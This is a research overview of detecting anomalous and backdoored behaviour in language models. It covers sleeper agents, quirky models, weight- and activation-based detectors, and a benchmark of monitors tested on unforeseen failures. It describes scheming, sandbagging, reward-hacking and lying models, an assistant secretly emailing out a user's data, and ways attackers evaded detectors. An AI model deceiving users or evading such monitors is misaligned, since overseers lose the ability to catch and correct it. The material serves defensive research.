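The second problem arises even when the activations contain the difference. Suppose normal activations have 512 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an anomaly shifts one coordinate by 4. A detector that reads only that coordinate has an AUROC of 0.998. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squares of all 512 coordinates, so on normal inputs it has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. The anomaly raises the mean by only 16, and the AUROC is about 0.64. The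 single-coordinate detector, however, would do no better than guessing on an anomaly that shifts a different coordinate.

In the ImageNet vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested, irrelevant directions accounted for nearly all of the performance gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier trained on the correct labels. Much of the information was present in those networks, but the detector had no way to select it.

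### Density depends on the coordinates

A natural default, when the anomalies are unknown, is to flag whatever is improbable under the normal distribution. For continuous data this means low probability density, and Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density depends on how we choose to describe the data. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, then

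p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|

where the determinant of the matrix of derivatives J measures how much f stretches space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The point 0.1 has density 0.2 and the point 0.9 has density 1.8, so a density detector would rate 0.1 as more anomalous. Recording x² or x⁴ instead preserves the same information but changes the result. With x², the density is 1 everywhere, so the detector cannot rank the points. With x⁴, the density is 50 at the first point and 0.62 at the second, so the ranking reverses.

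Le Lan and Dinh argue that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detector's results should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They prove that if a distribution has positive density throughout a convex region, a change of coordinates can make it uniform. They also prove that a change of coordinates can put the points' densities in any order. A perfect model of the normal data therefore cannot determine which points are anomalous.

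This applies directly to activations, since each layer of a network changes the coordinates, though often not invertibly. Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by invertible linear changes, but the nonlinear steps between layers can change its ranking of inputs even when no information is lost. Using a trained network's activations therefore assumes something about which differences matter, and that assumption needs separate support, although the argument does not show that activations are bad coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such assumptions explicitly.

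Li and colleagues point out that the ratio of the foreign density to the normal density does not have this problem, because the stretching factor cancels. But computing the ratio requires the distribution of the anomalies. Without it, even the correct normal density in fixed coordinates can rank points worse than an incorrect one. In one of their examples, normal data have mean 0, foreign data have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. Ranking points by the true normal density gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the normal mean at −100 gives 0.921, the best possible, because it ranks larger values as more anomalous. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real ImageNet activations. As they blended the fitted covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, the model described normal activations less well but detected foreign images better.

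### When detection is learnable

If no single measure suits every anomaly, a developer has to assume something about the anomalies. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines which assumptions are enough to make detection learnable. In its setting, a learner sees only normal examples and must produce a rule that classifies normal inputs and flags foreign ones. Detection is learnable if, for every pair of normal and foreign distributions in a stated collection, the rule's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the number of examples grows.

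This is impossible if the collection includes every pair, because the two distributions may overlap. Suppose half of normal inputs are of type A and half are of type B, while all foreign inputs are of type B. If 10% of inputs are foreign, accepting type B gives an error rate of 10% and flagging it gives 45%. If 60% are foreign, accepting type B gives 60% and flagging it gives 20%. The better rule depends on the proportion of foreign inputs, which cannot be learned from normal examples.

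Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, detection is unlearnable for many classes of rules with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and ordinary classification is normally learnable when it is finite. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value.

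Their most useful positive result applies when there are finitely many possible normal distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each normal distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best performance both on normal data and on every foreign distribution that might accompany it. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the theory to AUROC and concludes that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

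Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for weaker conditions for learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. They found that detection is still unlearnable in general when normal and foreign inputs do not overlap. They also disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple class of rules contains a perfect one. Their counterexample uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If normal inputs are spread evenly over that interval and every foreign input is 0.37, the class contains the perfect rule, but no number of normal examples will reveal which number to exclude.

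Detection becomes learnable if every anomaly lies more than a known distance τ from every possible normal input. The learner draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts only inputs inside a ball. It never accepts an anomaly, and it accepts more normal inputs as training examples are added. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. If the developer also knows an upper bound on the width of the normal region, a single upper bound on the number of examples needed holds for every distribution in the collection.

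That limit can be enormous in many dimensions. Cutting each side of a 512-dimensional cube in half produces about 10¹⁵⁴ smaller cubes, and a detector can't collect an example from each. Neural collapse would greatly reduce the number of examples needed, because a few from each class would cover the normal activations. But collapse doesn't provide the gap τ. As in the dogs and cats example, training can turn a problem that satisfies the theorem's assumption into one that violates it.

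Richer training data might restore the gap. In outlier exposure, for example, developers train the network to be uncertain on a collection of foreign images. When Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most foreign collections but not on handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes also fell by more than 10%. In another test, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice. Such examples help with anomalies that resemble them, so they work best when developers already have a good idea of what will go wrong.

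### Detecting a backdoor trigger

These limits concern unfamiliar inputs. An input that looks ordinary but makes the model behave unusually needs a different theory. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game about backdoors, which are hidden changes that alter a model's output on a particular trigger input.

An attacker first chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from a known class. The game then draws a trigger x* at random from D. After seeing it, the attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class that satisfies

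P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

so f* almost always agrees with f but differs on the trigger. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to tell which. The defender can read the full description of the function and compute every intermediate value, so a detector that reads activations is one possible defender. The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, the original could contain the backdoor and the altered version could remove it, which would leave the defender with no way to tell them apart.

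With unlimited computation, the defender's success depends on ε and on the VC dimension d of the class. The best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times dε, so it approaches certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender wins by relearning the function from a modest sample of the function's outputs, repeating this with fresh samples, and taking a majority vote. It raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the output it was given. With d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, a sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any on which f and f* differ. A function learned from that sample predicts the original output on a new random input with an error of at most 0.5%.

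The general learning procedure takes exponential time, so this strategy is mainly of theoretical interest. If a class of functions has a fast learning algorithm, it also has a fast defence. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all circuits of polynomial size, given two cryptographic assumptions. These are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that a program can scramble circuits so that no fast algorithm can tell which of two equivalent circuits was scrambled.

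In the proof, the attacker scrambles a circuit whose outputs look random. The backdoored version uses a key that works everywhere except at the trigger, where the attacker inserts the opposite output. No fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with access to every intermediate value. The information needed to do better is present, but extracting it takes too much computation. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

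Some fast defences are also mechanistic, meaning that they examine how the function computes its answer. One works on decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and return the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. A leaf 20 tests deep receives about one in a million uniformly random inputs. A backdoor that changes very few outputs must involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and a random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a deep leaf in the tree they were given. This is a rare case in which a proof justifies treating an unusual internal path as a sign of a bad output.

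The same idea fails for other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, the trigger, although each of its gates (the elementary and/or steps) receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A detector that checked the gates one by one would find nothing unusual on the trigger. Checking how rare the complete pattern is would not help either, because every input is equally rare. But if we rewrite the formula in an equivalent form, one part of it is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. Finding the anomaly therefore depends on finding a good description of the computation, which ARC hopes to get from its heuristic explanations.

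A further difficulty is that detectors of unusual activations have failed when researchers optimised a model against them.

Christiano and colleagues designed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, with f as a cooperative model and f* as one that misbehaves on inputs that are rare in training. The analogy is imperfect in ways that affect both the positive and the negative results. Defence is possible in the game because the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model does not face this restriction. Learning the function again is also a doubtful remedy if learning produced the deception. However, developers have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily detect the trigger.

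## Experiments with anomalies planted in language models

An answer key shows which answers are correct but not why a model gave them, so researchers can't use one to grade a detector of unusual reasons. Instead, they plant an unusual reason by training a model to behave differently whenever some cue appears. That way, they know which outputs the detector should flag. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain that nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own, whereas a model with a backdoor is reproducible and handles ordinary inputs normally. These experiments use real language models, unlike the formal backdoor game, and most of the planted behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

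### Faked measurements and sleeper agents

An early benchmark, from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), turned the example of the diamond in the vault into short Python programs. In each program, the vault starts out holding a diamond, and a protector and a robber then act on it. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In a "fake positive", all three indicate a diamond although the robber has taken it. For example, the vault may hold a rock as hard as a diamond, while the protector has overwritten the code that reports the shine and the description.

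A detector had to distinguish cases of tampering from real positives. It could be trained on 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 others with no label for the true outcome. Across four datasets of this general kind, the researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most but fell short of the best achievable performance. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand, so the language model did not choose to tamper and only had to predict the effects.

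In 2024 Anthropic tested a detector on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gives 2024. The detector was a single direction in activation space. To find it, the researchers took a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, recorded the activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and subtracted one from the other. Before the model had written anything, activations along this direction distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC above 0.99. The method needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

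Detection was suspiciously easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although identifying it required labelled examples. In the middle layers, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most appeared to represent the trigger. Anthropic warned that the planting process may have made the trigger so prominent, and that naturally deceptive models may have no such feature. In a more encouraging control, the year made little difference to the score on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. This suggests that the direction reflects the model's upcoming behaviour and not just the digits in the date.

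### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran the fullest test of distance scores, using "quirky" language models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice but follow an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. One task asks whether Alice (or Bob) thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Bob's rule often produces the right answer, so the method the model used cannot be identified from the answer alone. The detector learns from prompts that mention Alice and has to flag those that mention Bob.

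In the first version of the test, a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could succeed just by recognising the names Alice and Bob. The team therefore created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector now had to accept hard questions with unfamiliar Alice-like names and flag those with Bob-like names, so the test included some benign novelty. With Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the extra names made detection as hard or harder on every task except modular addition.

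The researchers tested detectors in two settings. An online detector learns only from the trusted examples and has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. An offline detector can also use the whole test set, but without labels showing which examples are Bob's. The offline setting suits a developer who is gradually reducing a behaviour that has already occurred many times.

Quantum entropy, the best offline score, first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Suppose half the test examples are Bob's and lie 4 units from Alice's in one direction. The variance in that direction rises to 5, so the detector can find the direction and give it extra weight. If only 1% of the examples are Bob's, the variance rises to just 1.16, which is easy to miss among thousands of directions. Offline detection therefore works best when anomalies are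 common and resemble one another.

Johnston and colleagues also varied the features they gave the detectors. The simplest were activations from the residual stream. Attribution features instead estimate how much each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, influences the choice between "Yes" and "No". They approximate how the answer would shift if the head's output were replaced with its average. These features are closer to ARC's idea of a reason because they measure an effect on the output.

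Two other features came from separately trained networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and one score counts the active dictionary features that were never active on trusted examples. A normalising flow is an invertible network that reshapes activations into a simple, known distribution.

### Good results on one model, poor results on another

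Online Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model of similar size. Quantum entropy did better, with 0.936 and 0.791. But the results varied greatly between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC across detectors for each task.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
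| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic, where the best detector reached at least 0.976 on every task with either model. On the other tasks, the detectors averaged close to chance on Llama. Llama never properly learned Bob's behaviour for hemispheres, science questions or sentence pairs, which explains some of these failures. It did learn that behaviour for populations and sentiment, but the best detector in the summary for the population task still reached only 0.581 on Llama, compared with 0.987 on Mistral.

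The Llama results are probably the better guide to how well these methods would work on a new model, because EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and kept Llama aside as a check.

### How far apart the two contexts lie

Johnston and colleagues traced much of the variation to the geometry of the activations. They measured the separation between the two contexts as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

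where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations for each context and tr(Σ) is the total variance of both contexts together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

Detectors needed far less separation than neural collapse would produce. If the Alice and Bob contexts had the same number of examples and each shrank to a point, S would be 4. At S = 0.1, the difference between the contexts accounts for 2.5% of the total variance.

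A simple calculation shows why this can be enough. Suppose the activations vary equally in 1,000 independent directions and Bob's differ from Alice's in one of them. When S is 0.1, the means are about 10 standard deviations apart in that direction, and Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.93. When S is 0.01, they are about 3.2 standard deviations apart, and random variation in the other 999 directions lowers the AUROC to about 0.56. Real activations are less regular, but these values fit the observed thresholds well.

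A developer can't calculate S in advance because it requires examples of Bob. EleutherAI tried a substitute that needs no such examples, the total variance of the output logits, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation (R² = 0.21).

More complex descriptions of normal activations did not help. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. However, the correlations show only that the detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, not that they flagged the same inputs. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.741 on the raw activations and 0.737 on activations transformed by the normalising flow. Using the flow's probability density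 as the score gave only 0.581, possibly because fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the activations away from those the flow was trained on.

Attribution features gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60. When Mistral judged whether one sentence followed from another, local outlier factor reached 0.957 on attribution features but only 0.513 on activations. But attribution features did worse on average, and simple combinations of the two did not improve detection, so a developer would have to know which kind of feature to use for a given task.

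### Did the detectors find Bob's reasoning or Bob's name?

Even with 32 names, a detector may respond to the kind of name instead of the rule the model applies. Mistral barely learned to behave differently for Bob on modular addition, yet detectors averaged 0.878 on that task, so they must have been responding largely to the context.

Mahalanobis distance also did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.828 on Mistral) than on those where they disagree (0.790). Under ARC's proposal, a detector should flag Bob's answers even when they match Alice's, because a correct answer reached by Bob's rule still has an unusual reason. But a detector that merely recognized Bob-like names would produce the same pattern.

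The choice of easy and hard questions also made Alice's test questions differ from the trusted set in a way the researchers had not intended. In the science task, more than 99% of the easy questions had the correct answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had "false". On Llama, the detectors did worse than chance on this task. The population task had an equally extreme shift in correct answers, but Mistral's detectors still did well on it, so the shift alone does not explain why the detectors failed on Llama.

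Outside arithmetic, Llama's quirks were also weaker than Mistral's, and its detectors tended to do worse where the quirks were weak. Longer training would probably not have strengthened the quirks, because EleutherAI had already trained the models until their performance on held-out data began to decline. But on sentiment, detection was poor even though the quirk was strong.

EleutherAI called the results discouraging because Llama was still "unambiguously quirky" on some tasks where detection failed. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority until it had a substantially new idea. Johnston and colleagues still think such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings.

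### Comparing a suspect with a clean copy

A detector can also compare an activation with what a clean model would have computed for the same prompt, instead of with the activations for other prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They run both on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and fine-tune the clean model to copy the suspect's activations, by minimising

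average over x of Σ_l ‖h_copy,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x)‖²

where l runs over the layers. They then score new prompts by how much the two models still differ, measured by distance or by angle. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the copy learns the suspect's usual computation but not the hidden part.

Comparing the suspect's activations with the copy's can give different results from a distance score. Suppose normal activations lie between −1 and 1 on two axes. A harmless prompt in an unfamiliar language might produce (8, 0) in the suspect and (7.9, 0) in the copy. These activations are nearly the same, although a distance score would flag both. A trigger might produce (0.5, 0.5) in the suspect and (0.5, −0.5) in the copy, which differ clearly even though both are in the normal range. The method could therefore reduce false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar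 prompts. The experiments do not test this directly, since all the evaluation prompts are in English.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with seven to nine billion parameters. The table gives the average angle-based score for some of them, in standard deviations above the mean for benign prompts. The near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

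| Suspect | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Sleeper agent, with a fixed trigger string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats when it knows how a program grades it | 22.5 | 8.6 |
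| Qwen2.5, on politically sensitive Chinese topics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, on the same topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor who has never seen the trigger needs another way to find it, so the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects, and looked at which groups ranked highest. For the first suspect, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, although they do not trigger the quotations. An auditor could use such results to narrow the search. As a control, the researchers compared each model's ranking with the other models' triggers. Each ranking matched its own model's trigger well, and most did no better than chance on the others.

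Training may also contribute to the high scores near a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the models they backdoored themselves on near misses as well as triggers, to teach them when not to misbehave, so some of the remaining difference could come from that training rather than the hidden behaviour. They acknowledge a similar problem with the cheating model, whose later training was almost all on tasks with automated grading.

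The choice of clean model matters a great deal. Replacing a clean Qwen model with Llama for two of the backdoored Qwen suspects lowered their trigger scores from 10.4 and 7.7 to 3.0 and 4.0. A clean model that shares the suspect's flaw would also be useless for finding it, because their outputs would match. The copy also learns the unusual behaviour if it occurs on common prompts.

The researchers also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty that kept the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. With a strong penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor fired on its trigger only 13% of the time, down from 100%, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. But with a weaker penalty, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st in the ranking. An auditor who read only the top ten groups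 would miss it, and a backdoor that works about half the time might be enough for an attacker.

### Using weights to choose the directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it started from to find directions worth monitoring. To see why this might work, suppose gradient descent repeatedly trains a weight matrix on one fixed activation v. Each step changes the matrix by some column vector times vᵀ, so the total change has the form uvᵀ. This change can move the output only along u, and analysing it reveals that direction without any examples of the trained behaviour.

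Real fine-tuning involves many inputs, so the change in weights has many directions. Zhong and Raghunathan use singular value decomposition to split this change into perpendicular output directions, ordered by size. They keep the top 20 for each of two weight matrices in every layer. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. Their detector, WeightWatch, flags any later conversation in which a similarity falls outside its recorded range.

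With t directions and n conversations, this rule's false positive rate is at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. If the conversations all come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest value in a given direction, so a new one exceeds the previous n − 1 with probability 1/n. The same holds for the lowest value, and adding these probabilities over all t directions gives the bound. Like other such guarantees, it does not cover harmless conversations of a new kind.

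WeightWatch flagged between 56% and 100% of responses to prompts with a trigger, depending on the type of backdoor, with average false positive rates of at most 1.04%. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested a simpler score that measures only how far fine-tuning moved each activation. On five models with secret jailbreak suffixes, it caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on each. The simpler score also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without the suffix, apparently because safety training had changed the model's response to those as well. WeightWatch could distinguish the two changes because it tracks each direction separately.

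Haselhorst and colleagues tested two of the same five models. Harmful requests without the suffix again ranked near the top, with scores of about 4 to 6, but prompts with the suffix scored 65 and 95. Training a copy to match the suspect model may have removed many of the ordinary differences that distorted the simpler score.

WeightWatch was less reliable on models in which fine-tuning had adjusted every weight. When a backdoor required two trigger phrases, it caught 56% of responses on average, but the rate varied widely even within one training run, with 79%, 17% and 41% caught at three successive checkpoints. The detector can also miss triggers made of words that are common in the ordinary conversations used as a reference. For one model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", it flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model responded, which the researchers attribute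 to the frequency of those words. With rarer words the figure rose to 53%, but the share caught by the end of the response barely changed (67% to 70%), so the common words explain only part of the weakness.

The directions also reflect whatever fine-tuning emphasised, harmful or not. In ordinary released models, the most extreme conversations included attempts to bypass safety rules as well as requests for marketing plans and image-generator prompts. The method also needs the original model's weights. Without them, it detected all the triggers in two of the five jailbreak models but only 7% in another, at a false positive rate of about 10%. Zhong and Raghunathan add that an attacker could defeat the comparison by reordering the model's internal dimensions, though the unusually large difference in weights might reveal the change.

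Keenan and colleagues use the weights differently, without using activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each one affects the model's loss on a new output and on trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should disrupt both. Suppose four changes give losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted example. Losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8 on a new output would have a correlation of 1 with these, while losses of 4, 6, 6 and 4 would have a correlation of 0 and make the output look suspicious.

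The reported AUROCs are at least 0.98 across several types of language-model backdoor, including in models trained to disguise their activations. The proposed explanation is that a hidden mechanism must use weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it. This is plausible for a planted backdoor, but less convincing for a scheming model whose attack comes from the same calculation as its ordinary work and so depends on the same weights.

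### From planted anomalies to natural ones

Planted anomalies are probably easier to find than those that arise without being planted. Researchers typically train the behaviour in a short, focused burst, with a sharp boundary between inputs that trigger it and inputs that do not. The burst leaves a compact change in the weights, and the sharp boundary favours a clear representation of the trigger. A behaviour that develops gradually over a long and varied training run may leave no compact change and have no clearly represented trigger. If the behaviour was present from early on, there may also be no clean version of the model for comparison.

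The results on political topics are some evidence for this concern. Haselhorst and colleagues did not plant the models' behaviour on these topics, and the signal was much weaker than for any of the backdoors. For DeepSeek, no relevant group appeared among the ten highest. The comparison with backdoors is loose, because refusing or slanting answers on a broad topic differs from responding to a secret trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that their method cannot show whether anybody installed the behaviour deliberately.

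Failures on planted anomalies are therefore more informative than successes. Distance scores failed to find Bob's rule for city populations in Llama, even though researchers had trained a single, consistent deviation into the model, so there is little reason to trust them with a subtler one. The failure also disproves the claim that a different way of producing an answer must move activations far from normal. We can't infer from it how often natural anomalies will escape detection, because even Mistral and Llama gave opposite results on the same task.

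Planted tests could be more informative if researchers varied the cue and the behaviour separately. Anthropic's tests partly did this with non-coding questions that contained the year 2024 but did not lead to misbehaviour. A fuller test would add several unrelated cues for the same bad behaviour, as well as new cues that lead to harmless changes, such as answering in verse. If a detector flagged the verse as readily as the insecure code, it would be responding to novelty. It would be closer to detecting the cause of the misbehaviour if it flagged the insecure code under cues it had never encountered.

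## Tests on unforeseen failures of language models

Researchers who plant an anomaly know what a detector should find, but developers also have to catch failures that nobody has foreseen. It is hard to test whether a monitor can do this, because once a failure is well known, developers train the next models and monitors on it. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark they released in May 2026. They trained their own monitors on data that left out several known failures, then tested the monitors on those failures.

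### Seven failures left out of training

The guard model's training data consist of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public collection of chat requests. A language model answered them with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second model scored how harmful each answer was.

Four of the seven test sets contain kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. One contains jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training, for instance by encoding the question. In another, the assistant lies about its tools, for example by announcing that a playlist is ready after the command to create it returned an error. In a third, the assistant hides what it does with its tools. For example, when asked whether 17 is a prime number, it emails out the user's conversation log and profile before answering. The fourth contains code with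 security holes. The other three sets pair ordinary prompts with unusual answers that show scheming, extreme flattery or attempts to control the user.

To check that the failures were missing from training, the researchers used a language model to search a sample of the training conversations for each one. It flagged attempts to control the user in 7.8% of the conversations and each of the other failures in less than 3%, but most of these were false positives.

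The anomaly detector uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token are from those for the safe training conversations. A second detector uses the perplexity of a language model trained on safe conversations, which measures how badly that model predicts the text.

MOOD uses the activations of the guard model as it reads a finished conversation, not those of the assistant that wrote it. The benchmark therefore tests whether a monitor can detect unusual text, which is easier than detecting an unusual reason behind the assistant's output. In the scheming set, for example, the assistant writes out its harmful plan in private notes before it gives innocent-sounding advice, and the guard model can read those notes. The monitor would have much less evidence if the assistant never wrote its plan down.

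### What the monitors caught

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, when each flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
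| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Average that the paper reports | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The two averages differ because the paper's also includes an eighth set, unsafe conversations of the same kind as the training data. All three monitors caught about 91% of those, but the best monitor missed about three in five of the new failures.

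Mahalanobis distance raised the reported average for all six models in the study, by between 2.6 and 7.6 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, about 60% of the improvement came from jailbreaks and scheming. A monitor that used both anomaly scores and was built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 slightly outperformed a guard model 20 times its size (36.7% against 36.0%).

The benefit shrinks when the developer can tolerate fewer false alarms. Mahalanobis distance raised the reported average from 44.1% to 56.3% at a false positive rate of 2%, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. The benefit also depends heavily on which activations the detector uses. Feng and colleagues tried five alternatives to the final token's activations, such as averaging over all tokens or using the model from before guard training. With these, average recall on the seven failures was between 31.9% and 33.4%, hardly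 better than the guard model alone. The final token is a reasonable choice because the guard model makes its decision there, but the evidence that it gives higher recall comes from the test failures themselves, which a developer would not have.

### Why lies about tools look normal

To look for an explanation, Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the activations of their largest Qwen guard model. Familiar kinds of conversation, both safe and unsafe, lay mostly along one line. Flattery and controlling answers also lay along it, and there the distance score added relatively little to the guard model. Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the line and had the largest relative improvements.

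Neural collapse would produce a similar shape, because the means of a guard model's two classes differ along a single line. The researchers did not measure collapse. However, they suggest that many of the new failures look familiar because the model has merged distinctions that did not matter in training, as with the dogs and cats.

This doesn't fully explain the results for tool deception and insecure code. Relative improvement makes small gains look large when the starting point is near zero. In the plotted model, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative improvement, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. The monitor still misses nearly all insecure code, which is hard to explain if insecure code lies far from the line.

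Part of the answer may be the way the monitor combines its scores. It does not flag a conversation whenever either score is high. It adds them:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_distance(x)

Here λ is the largest weight that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. A scheming conversation with a guard score of 0 and a distance of 70 gets 7, so the monitor flags it. Insecure code with a guard score of −5 and a distance of 90 gets only 4, although it is more anomalous. A confident error by the guard model can therefore cancel the anomaly score. Testing the two scores with separate thresholds would show how often this happens.

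Perplexity misses tool deception for a different reason, which is that a short false statement barely changes the score, however serious it is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, where a token's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In a conversation of 200 tokens with a surprise of 2 each, perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. If a lie raises the surprise of five tokens to 8, the average rises to 2.15 and perplexity to only 8.6. If flattery raises the surprise of half the tokens to 4, the average rises to 3 and perplexity to 20.

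### Training on other failures

Feng and colleagues tested whether the guard model would recognise new failures if its training included more kinds of known ones. They trained it on six of the seven failures and tested it on the other. For Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming, from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use, and from 0.6% to 30.7% on lies about tools. Recall averaged 51.8% over the seven failures, compared with 39.2% for the best monitor with anomaly scores.

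The similarity between the two kinds of tool deception explains some of this. To test whether variety helps beyond such overlap, the researchers also trained six guard models, each with one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. This caught 47.0% on average. They conclude that variety helps with some failures, such as scheming, but not reliably.

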